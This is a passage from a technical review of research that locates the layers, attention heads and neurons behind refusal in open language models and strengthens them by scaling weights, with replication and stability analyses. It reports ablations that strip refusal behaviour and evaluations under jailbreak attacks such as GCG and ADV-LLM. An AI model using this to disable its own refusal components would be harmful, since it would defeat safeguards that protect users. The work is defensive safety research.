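The test assumes that scaling up a safety layer strengthens the safety mechanism and makes the model refuse more harmless questions. It also assumes that adding any other layer reduces these refusals, because safety-related weights then make up a smaller share of the amplified weights. As the test amplifies more layers, the number of refusals should therefore rise until the last safety layer is added, then fall.

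Both halves of this assumption are open to doubt. Scaling a layer unrelated to safety might raise refusals by disturbing the model, or lower them by making the replies incoherent. Each step also adds to the total disturbance, so a change in the number of refusals may come from all the scaled layers together rather than from the newest one. A single peak makes sense only if the safety layers are next to each other, which is part of what the method is supposed to show.

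Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce this stage. The original code for deciding whether a reply was a refusal was unavailable, so they used two substitutes, keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge. One of them labeled 100 replies from each model by hand to check the substitutes. Agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 for GPT-4 and from 0.70 to 0.93 for keyword matching. But even before any scaling, neither substitute gave the published number of refusals for Llama 2. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the later disagreement between the two studies is about layers and how much comes from counting refusals differently.

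They then kept the lower end of each original range and searched for the upper end, using GPT-4 as the judge. Besides the original questions, they used two sets of the same size from OR-Bench. The original ranges in this table are those in Baek's slides.

| Model | Original safety layers | Upper end in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6–14 | Peaks at 16, 20, 24 and 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6–12 | Peaks at 13, 16 and 28 |
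| Gemma 2B | 6–11 | No precise upper end on the original questions |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | No minimum on either OR-Bench set |

For Llama 2, the curves on the new questions had several peaks, which is hard to reconcile with a single continuous run of safety layers. The highest points also moved when the questions changed. For Llama 3, the peak at layer 13 is close to the original upper end of layer 12, but a run that reached layer 28 would cover most of the model's 32 layers. For Phi-3-mini on the original questions, the minimum seemed to be at the last layer, far from layer 15.

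There is good evidence that harmful and harmless prompts diverge in these layers, but little evidence for the exact boundaries, and the replication did not test the lower ones. Both numbers in "layers 6 to 12" of Llama 3 are therefore only rough guides for anyone who plans to scale or freeze those layers.

### Scaling one layer at a time

A simpler test avoids the growing run. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, wanted to find ordinary training examples that weaken a model's safety during fine-tuning, and for this they needed the layer most closely tied to refusal. They scaled the attention and MLP weights of a single layer up or down by 10% or 20%, left the rest of the model alone and counted refusals on harmless prompts that look harmful. The sensitivity of layer $\ell$ is

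$$k_\ell=\max_{\alpha\in\{0.1,\,0.2\}}\frac{c^{+}_\ell(\alpha)-c^{-}_\ell(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

where $c^{+}_\ell(\alpha)$ is the number of refusals with the layer's weights multiplied by $1+\alpha$, and $c^{-}_\ell(\alpha)$ is the number with them multiplied by $1-\alpha$. Suppose that at $\alpha=0.1$ the model refuses 90 prompts with a layer strengthened and 50 with it weakened. The ratio is then $40/0.1=400$. A layer that raises refusals whichever way one scales it gets a score near zero, so the formula filters out layers that merely disturb the model.

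Layer 13 was the most sensitive in Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama 3, weakening layer 13 sharply reduced refusals, and strengthening it sharply increased them. With changes above 20%, many layers stopped following this trend and behaved erratically. Scaling the gate, up and down matrices of a gated MLP by 1.2 makes an active neuron's contribution about $1.2^3\approx1.7$ times as large, because their effects multiply.

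This test doesn't rely on the assumptions about dilution and consecutive layers, because it tests each layer on the same unmodified model. It also checks both directions, whereas the growing run uses a single value of $\alpha$ for each model. However, it always singles out a layer, even if the scores are nearly equal, and it would miss layers that affect refusal only in combination. Both tests are limited because they count refusals of harmless prompts, and the layer that most affects over-refusal may not be the one that most affects refusal of harmful requests.

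The result for Llama 3 has another gap because Li, Li and colleagues did not test layers 6 to 10. They started at layer 11, citing the safety-layers paper for the claim that earlier layers lack safety awareness, but that paper's range for Llama 3 starts at layer 6. Their result therefore shows only that layer 13 is the most sensitive of the layers from 11 upward.

Some separate evidence also supports layer 13. Li, Li and colleagues used the internal states at each layer from 11 to 31 to predict which examples in an ordinary instruction dataset would most damage Llama 3's safety. They then fine-tuned the model on each layer's selection to see which prediction was best. The examples chosen with layer 13 raised the attack success rate most on all three of their safety tests. The states at this layer evidently contain a lot of information about refusal, though this experiment again left out the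 first eleven layers.

### Copying weights from a safety-trained model

Scaling tests start from a finished chat model, whereas *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) copies selected weights from a model with safety training into a model of the same architecture without it. If the hybrid refuses requests that the recipient used to answer, the copied weights must be responsible.

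The experiments used two pairs of models. The first pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 28 layers, and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it trained further on about 15,000 safety examples. The second pair is Llama 3.1 8B and saferlhf_ultra_sft, which have 32 layers each. This comparison may be less clean, because Zong and colleagues describe saferlhf_ultra_sft as a fine-tuned version of the *instruct* variant of Llama 3.1 8B. If the Llama model in the pair is the plain pre-trained one, the two also differ in general chat training.

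Three of the four benchmarks, AdvBench, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest, contain harmful prompts, and the fourth is OR-Bench. TwinPrompt and SGXSTest pair each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart. From each harmful set, Zong and colleagues kept up to 30 prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. This selection makes the effect of copying easy to see, but the scores do not estimate how safe a hybrid would be on ordinary harmful prompts. The researchers inspected all replies by hand.

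Copying all the MLP weights transferred much more refusal than copying all the attention weights.

| Pair | Benchmark | Refusals with MLP weights copied | Refusals with attention weights copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe | TwinPrompt | 19 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| | SGXSTest | 17 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| | AdvBench | 27 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 | TwinPrompt | 21 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| | SGXSTest | 4 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
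| | AdvBench | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

On a larger set of 100 harmful prompts, used only for the RealSafe pair, copying the MLPs produced 61 refusals and copying attention produced 8. However, the comparison favors the MLPs because they hold more weights, about four times as many as attention in the Llama model and about seven times as many in the Qwen-based model. For the RealSafe pair, copying the MLPs produced between 2.7 and 8.5 times as many refusals as copying attention, so attention may do about as well per weight.

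The experiment measures only which weights carry the difference between the two models, so its result doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that attention heads detect harmful words. A model without safety training may already attend to the word "bomb" but lack the step from detecting the word to refusing, and safety training could have put most of that step in the MLPs.

#### Layers 8 to 11

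To narrow down which layers carry refusal, Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and ran a greedy search. The search first copies the single block that produces the most refusals, then keeps adding whichever remaining block helps most until it has copied them all. If blocks tie, it picks the one whose hybrid gives more safe replies that aren't refusals. They ran one search for each combination of two pairs and three harmful benchmarks, and the block of layers 8 to 11 came first in all six.

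This block came first in all six searches, but by small margins. On its own, it beat the runner-up by one prompt out of 30 in four of them (7 to 6, 10 to 9, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0). In the other two it tied with other blocks and won on the tie-break, and in one of those, on the Llama pair, no block produced any refusals. On the 100-prompt set it came first again, with 13 refusals against 11 for layers 20 to 23. Six first places are probably not luck, although the searches within each pair are not independent because they share the same weights.

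Other hybrids in the same study also suggest that refusal is not strongly concentrated in the middle layers. On the 100 prompts, copying both attention and MLP weights for five layers at the beginning, middle or end of the RealSafe model gave 8 refusals each time. Copying the second half of the model gave 44 refusals and the first half only 24, even though layers 8 to 11 are in the first half. In the Llama pair, the first half was clearly more important, giving 18 refusals on TwinPrompt while the second half gave none.

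#### Adding blocks can lower refusal

In five of the six searches, refusals fell at some point as more blocks were copied. If each block contributed independently, refusals would rise with every block copied. The table shows the number of refusals after each step.

| Pair and prompts | 1 block | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe, TwinPrompt (30) | 7 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 19 | – |
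| RealSafe, SGXSTest (30) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 17 | – |
| RealSafe, AdvBench (30) | 10 | 17 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 27 | – |
| RealSafe, larger set (100) | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 | – |
| Llama 3.1, TwinPrompt (30) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1, SGXSTest (30) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1, AdvBench (30) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |

Several of these declines amount to a single prompt, which could easily be chance, since the models sampled their replies with some randomness. The search also picks the best result at each step using the same prompts it reports on, which inflates the earlier scores and makes the final step, which leaves no choice, look worse. The fall from 64 to 61 on the larger set is too small to prove much, but the falls from 24 to 19 and from 8 to 4 are harder to dismiss. The block responsible differed between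 searches, so there is no single harmful block to leave out.

The Llama pair gives better evidence that blocks interact, but in the opposite direction. Its eight blocks produced a total of 3 refusals on TwinPrompt when copied one at a time and 21 when copied together. The last block added, layers 20 to 23, accounted for 9 of the 21, although it had produced none on its own. A researcher who tested only single blocks would have concluded that this model's MLPs barely affect refusal.

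The blocks that transfer refusal also transfer over-refusal. When all of RealSafe's MLP weights were copied, the hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, which were chosen in a similar way to the harmful ones. It refused only 2 when just the attention weights were copied. With six of the seven blocks copied, it refused 23 harmless prompts and slightly more harmful ones than with all seven (64 instead of 61). Copying only layers 8 to 11 caused one refusal of a harmless prompt but recovered little of the wanted refusal.

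### How well the methods agree

For the Llama 3 family, the three methods give similar results. The growing run gives layers 6 to 12, the single-layer test gives layer 13, and weight copying gives layers 8 to 11. The papers may number their layers slightly differently, so a difference of one layer is not meaningful. The methods agree less for models built on Qwen2.5, where the single-layer test gives layer 18 and weight copying gives layers 8 to 11. Here too, the single-layer test could not have given layers 8 to 10, because it started at layer 11.

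Some other methods point to shallower layers. The neurons that the removal score selects for SN-Tune lie mostly in the first several layers, and LED also finds its critical layers early in the model. The methods may be measuring different steps of the same process. A neuron in an early layer can respond to "bomb" at the position of that word, but the first stage of the safety-layers method uses only the last token of the prompt, from which the model starts its reply. Information about the harmful word takes several layers to reach that position and, if this explanation is right, arrives in the middle layers. None of the layer studies tests this directly.

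Layer-level results are mainly useful for narrowing the search for neurons and heads. Layers 6 to 12 of Llama 3 8B contain about 100,000 of the model's 459,000 hidden MLP units, so a search could start there and skip more than three-quarters of them. Amplifying all seven layers whole would be a mistake. They make up more than a fifth of the network, whereas the larger set of neurons that Zhao, Li and colleagues hold fixed in their defense of Qwen2.5 7B is 0.23% of that model's total. The seven layers also handle much of the processing needed to understand and answer ordinary requests. Li, Su and colleagues note that a model has to understand a harmful request before it can refuse it, and they find that the weights that matter for safety overlap with those that matter for ordinary tasks.

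## How to check that the right components were found

Every scoring method returns a list of top components, even if no particular components in the model are responsible for refusal, so a researcher has to test the list before amplifying anything on it. Li, Su and colleagues propose three criteria. *Reliability* means that changing the components changes how the model responds to harmful requests. *Locality* means that the same change does not affect the model's other abilities. *Convergent identifiability* means that the method selects the same components whichever set of harmful prompts the researcher uses. They note that earlier papers had mostly tested reliability and locality to some extent, but not convergent identifiability.

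These criteria do not cover whether the components respond only to harmful requests or also to prompts that are merely difficult or alarming, and this distinction matters for amplification.

### Removing the chosen components and random ones

The basic test is ablation with a control. The researcher sets the chosen components' output to zero and measures refusal, then does the same with an equal number of random components. Without the control, a drop in refusal might only mean that zeroing any set of components that large weakens refusal.

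Chu and colleagues removed detection heads in steps, up to 5% of all heads, and in a separate run removed safety neurons, up to 3% of all neurons. They started with the highest-scoring components and left the refusal heads intact. After each step they measured how much the refusal heads still contributed along the refusal direction. The contribution fell steeply in all six open-weight models they tested (4 to 8 billion parameters). Removing the same number of randomly chosen components barely changed it, averaged over 10 draws.

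This control is fairly weak, though. Chu's group drew the random neurons from the whole network, where most neurons add little to the residual stream, whereas the projection score is higher for neurons with large outputs. A stricter control would match the chosen neurons in both layer and output size. Chen and colleagues at least matched the layers in their patching experiment. The comparison with random neurons also measures an internal signal, not the model's behavior. Chu's group found that the number of safe replies fell sharply after ablation, but they reported no random control for that count.

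Ablation also needs a check that other abilities survive, because a model that can only produce gibberish has stopped refusing too. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues removed their safety neurons, scores on knowledge and mathematics hardly fell.

### Refusal wording and harm avoidance

A model can lose its usual refusal phrases and still withhold the harmful content. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) gives the clearest example. It identifies 50 of the 350,208 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B that strongly affect how a reply begins, measured by the gap between the model's scores for opening words such as "Sorry" and for words such as "Sure". These would count as safety neurons by the usual causal test, since setting them to zero cut the gap by 64%, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%.

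They then read the altered model's replies to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. In 57% of cases, the model replaced a stock refusal ("I'm unable to assist with that request") with a statement that the act is illegal and unethical, and gave no usable instructions. Another 18% of replies became unclear. Only three replies complied, and all three still contained disclaimers. Liu, Li and Wu conclude that the neurons control the refusal template and that the rest of the network avoids harm without them.

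That conclusion may be a little too reassuring, because the 96 unclear replies include some that began an article or story on the harmful subject, and the paper describes this group as more concerning than the warnings. Another experiment in the paper is harder to reconcile with the result. On the 16 prompts used to find the neurons, the same ablation reportedly turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. Those replies were only 60 tokens long, and if every reply without a refusal phrase was counted as compliance, the 12 would include any warnings. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results. Palo Alto Networks, where all three researchers work, announced the findings in Unit 42's *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, which reports that 80% of replies changed format but doesn't mention that almost none complied.

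Amplifying neurons like these to strengthen refusal might produce more replies that begin with "I'm unable to assist" without reducing the harmful content the model produces under attack. A score based on refusal phrases would still rise, so the causal test also needs a judge that checks for harmful content.

### Swapping outputs between harmful and harmless runs

Zeroing a head is a crude intervention, because later layers may never have received such an input during training. Activation patching avoids this problem by giving the head an output that it really produces on another prompt. Chu and colleagues ran their models on pairs of harmful and neutral prompts, swapped only the detection heads' output between the two runs, and measured the contribution $R$ of the refusal heads along the refusal direction. They report the share of the gap between the two runs that each swap explains:

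$$\text{forward}=\frac{R_{\text{harm}}-R_{\text{harm}\leftarrow\text{neut}}}{R_{\text{harm}}-R_{\text{neut}}},\qquad \text{backward}=\frac{R_{\text{neut}\leftarrow\text{harm}}-R_{\text{neut}}}{R_{\text{harm}}-R_{\text{neut}}}$$

The arrow shows where the detection heads' output came from. Suppose the refusal heads contribute 1.0 on a harmful prompt and 0.2 on its neutral twin. If using the detection heads' neutral output in the harmful run lowers the refusal heads' contribution to 0.76, the forward share is $0.24/0.8=30\%$.

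| Model | Forward (neutral output into the harmful run) | Backward (harmful output into the neutral run) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA-2 | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 | 19.5% | 59.8% |

The swap's advantage over ablation is that it isolates the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. If the detection heads supplied a constant signal that the refusal heads need on every prompt, ablation would cause a large drop, but swapping would do nothing. Chu's group instead ran the swap because, they say, ablation can't rule out that something further upstream drives both kinds of head. But ablation does rule this out, since zeroing the detection heads changes nothing upstream of them.

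This might partly explain the results in LLaMA-3, where ablation had a strong effect and the forward swap had almost none. Chu and colleagues suggest instead that the path from detection to refusal is more diffuse in this model, or that the signal partly bypasses the detection heads. They also note that the gap between harmful and neutral runs is much smaller in LLaMA-3 than in the other models, which makes any percentage of the gap less reliable.

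The backward share is larger than the forward share in every model. If the contributions added up, the two shares would be equal, because both swaps change the detection heads' output by the same amount, in opposite directions. A likely explanation is redundancy. Inserting a harm signal into a neutral run triggers much of the refusal response, but removing it from a harmful run leaves the model with other routes for detecting the harm. The detection heads therefore look like a good place to add signal, though they are not the only parts that detect harm.

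The experiment has no control that swaps the outputs of an equal number of random heads. Such a swap would also carry some information about the harmful word from one run to the other, so it is hard to say how much of the 20 to 35% is specific to the detection heads.

### Testing whether the signal is specific to harm

A component can pass all of these causal tests and still respond to something other than harmfulness. If it reacts to any difficult prompt, or to alarming words in harmless prompts, amplifying it will make the model refuse ordinary requests. Chu and colleagues tested this for the heads in three models. The table gives the heads' contribution along the refusal direction on four kinds of harmless prompt, as a percentage of their contribution on harmful prompts.

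| Harmless prompts | LLaMA-2, detection heads | LLaMA-2, refusal heads | Guanaco, detection heads | Guanaco, refusal heads | Qwen3, detection heads | Qwen3, refusal heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-looking (OR-Bench) | 26% | 62% | 34% | 41% | 30% | 36% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 9% | 50% | 9% | 20% | 7% | −6% |
| Difficult exam questions (MMLU) | 22% | 51% | 8% | 23% | 12% | 7% |
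| Neutral | 31% | 63% | 24% | 33% | 18% | 27% |

Guanaco shows much the same pattern as the other two models. Difficult prompts do not activate its heads, and harmful-looking prompts raise the signal only somewhat.

The refusal heads are less specific than the detection heads. This matters for amplification because scaling a head also scales what it adds on harmless prompts. In LLaMA-2, the refusal heads add 0.145 on harmless prompts that look harmful and 0.235 on harmful ones. Doubling their output would raise the first value to 0.290, above the original value for harmful prompts. The difference between the two kinds of prompt would also double, so the model might still distinguish them, depending on how later layers turn the signal into a reply.

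LLaMA-2 refused most of the harmful-looking prompts in the same group's over-refusal test, yet its refusal heads contribute no more on such prompts than on neutral ones. Either other components produce these false refusals, or the measurement misses the heads' contribution. Chu's group chose the refusal heads by what they add during the reply but tested them at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins. Repeating the test on the reply would help settle the question, and it would also be worth running on the safety neurons.

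### Testing whether another dataset gives the same set

Li, Su and colleagues built ten identification datasets for each method. One was the dataset from the method's original paper, and the other nine were samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large public collection of harmful questions and answers. They found a set of components with each dataset and calculated the intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard overlap:

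$$\text{IoU}(S_1,\dots,S_n)=\frac{|S_1\cap\dots\cap S_n|}{|S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n|}$$

The overlap is the number of components that appear in every set divided by the number that appear in at least one. The researchers then used the same method on ordinary instructions to find "utility" components, removed these from all ten sets, and calculated the overlap again.

| Method | Components | Overlap of ten sets | After deleting utility components |
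|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP (scores a weight by its effect on the loss) | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda (scores a weight by its effect on the output) | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| The removal score behind SN-Tune | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in small add-on matrices | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

They could not calculate an overlap for the safety layers because they failed to reproduce that method. SNIP and Wanda are the scores Wei and colleagues used in 2024. The ranges cover three or four models for each method, all with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The SNIP and Wanda ranges also cover several cutoffs.

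Li, Su and colleagues treat an overlap of 1 as ideal. That is a strict standard, because any method with a cutoff will add or drop borderline components when the scores shift slightly. Most of these overlaps are also far above chance, since two random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have an overlap of about 0.005. The methods are clearly finding something, but it is harder to tell what.

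The drop after deleting utility components gives a partial answer. Take the removal score on Llama 2 7B, where the overlap falls from 0.62 to 0.16. Suppose 1,000 neurons appear in at least one of the ten sets, so 620 appear in all of them. Deleting a neuron that appears in only some sets would raise the overlap, so the fall must come from deletions among the 620. To bring the overlap down to 0.16, at least 548 of them have to go, leaving 72 out of 452. In general, if the overlap falls from $p$ to $q$, the share of the common neurons that are also utility neurons is at least

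$$\frac{p-q}{p\,(1-q)}$$

This is 88% for Llama 2 and between 82% and 85% for the other three models. So most of the neurons that the removal score finds most consistently score just as high on ordinary instructions. Any score that never compares harmful prompts with harmless ones carries this risk. But a high score on ordinary instructions doesn't prove that the model needs the neuron for them, which may be why Zhao, Zhang and colleagues could remove their safety neurons with so little damage.

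#### Samples from one source look more stable than they are

The order in which Li, Su and colleagues added the datasets made a surprising difference to how much the last one lowered the overlap. For the removal score on Llama 3 8B, with utility neurons deleted, they started with the original dataset and added the nine samples one by one. The last sample lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, so the sets seemed to be converging on a stable core. When they reversed the order, adding the original dataset last lowered the overlap by 23.7%.

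The nine samples come from a single collection, and their average text embeddings are nearly identical, while the original dataset's differs slightly. Adding more samples from the same collection is therefore a weak test of whether a new source would give the same neurons.

They also built datasets that each cover a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets closer in meaning gave more similar sets of weights (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77), which suggests that the weights found this way partly reflect the subject of the prompts. These correlations are based on only five kinds of harm, or ten pairs, and not all are statistically significant. For the removal score, tested on twelve kinds, the correlations were weak (0.12 to 0.28).

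### Why the published overlaps disagree

Two other groups report much higher stability. Behrouzi and colleagues found an average overlap of 90.2% between the neurons their probe selected using two different harmful datasets, and 76.8% between runs with different random seeds. Chu and colleagues report values of 0.72 to 0.91 for safety neurons. The three groups measured different things, so these results do not necessarily contradict those from Li, Su and colleagues.

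| Study | How it scores neurons | What varied | Sets compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Su and colleagues | Effect of removal | Dataset, from two sources | Ten at once | 0.48–0.62 |
| Behrouzi and colleagues | Weight in a linear probe | Harmful dataset | Two | 0.84–0.95 |
| Behrouzi and colleagues | Weight in a linear probe | Random seed | Different seeds | 0.63–0.91 |
| Chu and colleagues | Projection onto the refusal direction | Subsample of the same 51 pairs | Two at a time | 0.72–0.91 |

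The same sets of neurons can look very stable when compared in pairs but only moderately stable when compared all at once. If ten datasets each yield 95 neurons from a pool of 100, and each misses a different 5, then any two sets share 90 neurons and together cover all 100, so the pairwise overlap is 0.90. But 50 neurons are missing from one set or another, so only 50 appear in all ten sets and the ten-way overlap is 0.50.

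The changes to the data also differ in size. Chu's group drew five random subsamples, each with 80% of their 51 prompt pairs. Any two subsamples share about four-fifths of their pairs, so similar results are expected. The group concludes that the circuit reflects the model and not the dataset, but this test can only show that the circuit doesn't depend on a handful of the pairs. Refusal heads, at 0.79 to 0.97, were somewhat more stable than neurons, and there is no figure for detection heads.

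Behrouzi's group used two separate harmful datasets, which is a stronger test, but they kept the harmless prompts the same, so half of the probe's training data didn't change. In nine of their ten models, switching the dataset altered the selection less than switching the random seed did. They presumably held the seed fixed when they compared datasets, because changing both would probably have altered the selection at least as much as changing the seed alone. Changing the harmful prompts, the harmless prompts and the seed together would probably give an overlap below 90%.

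The methods may differ in stability. The removal score keeps only neurons that rank near the top on all 200 harmful queries, so a few unusual queries can remove many neurons from the set. A probe and a projection combine information across prompts, which should make them less sensitive to any single prompt. They also compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, so deleting utility neurons might reduce their overlap less. Nobody has checked this by running all three methods on the same model with the same ten datasets.

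### Whether an unstable set can still be useful

Li, Su and colleagues say that their results concern consistency and do not negate what the methods have achieved in practice. Other evidence supports this view. If refusal is redundant, many different sets of neurons may be able to trigger it, and *Faithfulness to Refusal* found two nearly separate sets that can. The probe results also give little sign that stability predicts how well the method works. Among the ten models that Behrouzi and colleagues trained, Qwen2.5-7B had the least stable selection across seeds (63.3%) and ended with an attack success rate of 0.6%. Gemma 7B had a much more stable selection (85.9%) but the highest attack success rate, at 5.3%.

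How much instability matters depends on how the researcher will use the set. Amplification needs only some components that push toward refusal, so missing others is acceptable. Freezing components to protect refusal during later fine-tuning requires a more complete set, because the neurons left out can still change. Li, Su and colleagues also raise the possibility that other neurons take over when a developer freezes the chosen ones.

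Wrongly included neurons are a different problem. Training can leave a useless neuron almost unchanged, but scaling multiplies whatever the neuron does, including its part in ordinary answers. With the removal score, it would be a mistake to keep only the neurons that every dataset finds, because more than four-fifths of them also score high on ordinary instructions. A better check would be to build sets of neurons from several unrelated sources, amplify each set in turn, and compare the changes in harmful replies and in ordinary answers on prompts from yet another source. If the changes are similar, differences between the sets matter much less.

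## Strengthening by scaling weights or activations

The simplest way to strengthen refusal is to amplify components of the model, which requires only a list of components and a factor to multiply their output by. In the 2025 workshop paper *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, Chu, Sun and Weng located and edited detection heads and refusal heads. In their 2026 paper, they add safety neurons and test the three kinds of component separately and together on six chat models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters.

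### Multiplying the output weights

Chu and colleagues start from their ranked lists of heads and neurons and change two kinds of weight:

$$W^O_{\ell,h}\leftarrow\alpha_h\,W^O_{\ell,h},\qquad w_{\ell,j}\leftarrow\alpha_{\text{saf}}\,w_{\ell,j}$$

The method multiplies the output matrix of each head by $\alpha_h$ and the output column of each neuron by $\alpha_{\text{saf}}$. The factor $\alpha_h$ is 2.0 for the top 3% of detection heads and the top 3% of refusal heads, and $\alpha_{\text{saf}}$ is 1.5 for the top 1% of neurons. All other components keep a factor of 1. In LLaMA-3, this changes about 31 heads of each kind and 4,600 neurons, which together hold roughly 0.6% of the weights the model uses. The researcher then saves the changed matrices as an ordinary model file.

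For the same input, doubling a head's output matrix doubles the length of the vector the head adds to the residual stream but leaves its attention unchanged, because other weights determine attention. A detection head that gave "bomb" 30% of its attention still gives it 30%. Later heads and neurons take the altered stream as input, so their outputs change too.

The factors can therefore compound. If a signal passes from a detection head through a safety neuron to a refusal head, and each responds in proportion to its input, the final signal would be $2.0\times1.5\times2.0=6$ times as strong. In a real model, normalization limits this growth and much of the signal takes other routes, but the joint edit can still be much stronger than you would expect from any single factor.

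Scaling a neuron's activation has the same effect as scaling its output column, since $(\alpha a_j)\,w_j=a_j\,(\alpha w_j)$. In practice, a developer can switch off an activation multiplier for some requests, while a saved weight edit applies to all of them.

### Scaling one kind of component or several

The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard judged safe, first under GCG and then under ADV-LLM. The last column is the average over the six models.

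| Components scaled | LLaMA-3 | LLaMA-2 | Mistral | Guanaco | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 / 14 | 55 / 10 | 40 / 9 | 6 / 10 | 27 / 3 | 53 / 8 | 42.2 / 9.0 |
| Detection heads | 97 / 37 | 68 / 79 | 79 / 26 | 8 / 17 | 52 / 4 | 91 / 50 | 65.8 / 35.5 |
| Refusal heads | 92 / 54 | 75 / 57 | 65 / 16 | 18 / 26 | 46 / 4 | 88 / 15 | 64.0 / 28.7 |
| Safety neurons | 96 / 23 | 70 / 44 | 66 / 12 | 22 / 44 | 88 / 41 | 91 / 42 | 72.2 / 34.3 |
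| Both kinds of head | 99 / 89 | 87 / 92 | 86 / 48 | 30 / 41 | 56 / 12 | 93 / 19 | 75.2 / 50.2 |
| Heads and neurons | 97 / 27 | 95 / 99 | 87 / 68 | 45 / 71 | 89 / 43 | 100 / 29 | 85.5 / 56.2 |

Every kind of component helped on its own, and on average the full combination did best under both attacks. These gains are too large to be noise, since the standard deviation was at most 4.8 points when Chu's group repeated the GCG test with five random seeds. However, the group had optimized the GCG strings against the original models, which makes this an easier test than an attack on the edited ones. The gain reported in their abstract, from 43.2% to 69.7%, is smaller than the gain in the table because it matches their results with re-optimized strings.

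Some large failures don't show in the averages. With both kinds of head scaled, LLaMA-3 gave safe replies to 89% of ADV-LLM prompts, but adding the safety neurons cut this to 27%. It also lowered the safety rate on plainly worded harmful requests from 100% to 91%, so the edited model was worse than the original on the easiest test. On the Malicious Instruction prompts, adding the neurons lowered LLaMA-3's safety rate under ADV-LLM from 98% to 49%, below the original model's 63%.

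Qwen3 has a different problem, in that the best combination of components to scale depends on the attack, which a developer will not know in advance. Under ADV-LLM, scaling its detection heads alone raised its safety rate from 8% to 50%, but scaling the refusal heads as well lowered it to 19%. The same addition lowered the rate from 82% to 53% on the Malicious Instruction prompts. Under GCG, however, scaling all three kinds of component made every reply safe.

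Chu and colleagues conclude that the components complement one another, and the table supports this for LLaMA-2, Mistral and Guanaco. In Qwen2.5, nearly all the improvement comes from the neurons, and adding both kinds of head raises the scores by only one or two points. The LLaMA-3 result contradicts the simple view that a stronger signal at each stage makes a model safer. LLaMA-3 was also the outlier in their patching test, where its path from detection heads to refusal heads hardly showed up.

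They say they saved each model with its best setting from this table, which should mean heads only for LLaMA-3. But they report an MMLU accuracy of 63.12% for the saved LLaMA-3, which is the figure they give elsewhere for the setting with neurons. Heads alone gave 63.34%, so it is unclear which version of LLaMA-3 some of their later results describe.

#### Refusal phrases and safe content

Chu's group also scored the replies by searching for stock refusal phrases, and on average the results looked similar. But on plainly worded Malicious Instruction prompts, scaling everything in Guanaco raised the share of replies with a refusal phrase from 39% to 82%, while Llama Guard's safety rate fell from 63% to 38%. Part of the reason may be that the phrase list includes "However", "Instead" and "I understand", which can easily appear in a reply that gives harmful instructions. The edit may also have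 strengthened refusal wording more than refusal itself, as would be expected if some of the selected neurons, like those in *Perturbation Probing*, control the opening phrase of a refusal.

#### Multiplying compared with adding

An alternative to scaling components is to add the refusal direction to the residual stream on every prompt, which doesn't require selecting components. In a GCG test on three models, this raised the safety rate from 81% to 82% for LLaMA-3, from 45% to 70% for Mistral and from 59% to 96% for Qwen3. Scaling components raised it to 98%, 95% and 100%, respectively. The comparison depends on how strongly the direction is added, and a larger addition might have closed the gap but caused more over-refusal. In principle, multiplying has an advantage because it strengthens a signal in proportion to its size, whereas adding the same vector pushes harmless prompts as much as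 harmful ones.

### Why only some factors work

The choice of factor can go wrong, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model refuses when its total score along the refusal direction reaches 1.8. A disguised harmful prompt scores 1.0 without the safety neurons, which add 0.6. A borderline harmless prompt, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, scores 1.3 without them, and they add 0.35. The researcher multiplies only the safety neurons' contribution.

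| Factor | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.60 | 1.65 | Answers both |
| 1.2 | 1.72 | 1.72 | Answers both |
| 1.4 | 1.84 | 1.79 | Refuses only the harmful prompt |
| 1.5 | 1.90 | 1.825 | Refuses both |

The model refuses the harmful prompt when $1.0+0.6\alpha\ge1.8$, which requires a factor $\alpha$ of at least about 1.33. It answers the harmless prompt when $1.3+0.35\alpha<1.8$, which requires $\alpha$ to be below about 1.43. Only factors in this range give the right result on both prompts, and another pair of prompts might need a different range or have no factor that works.

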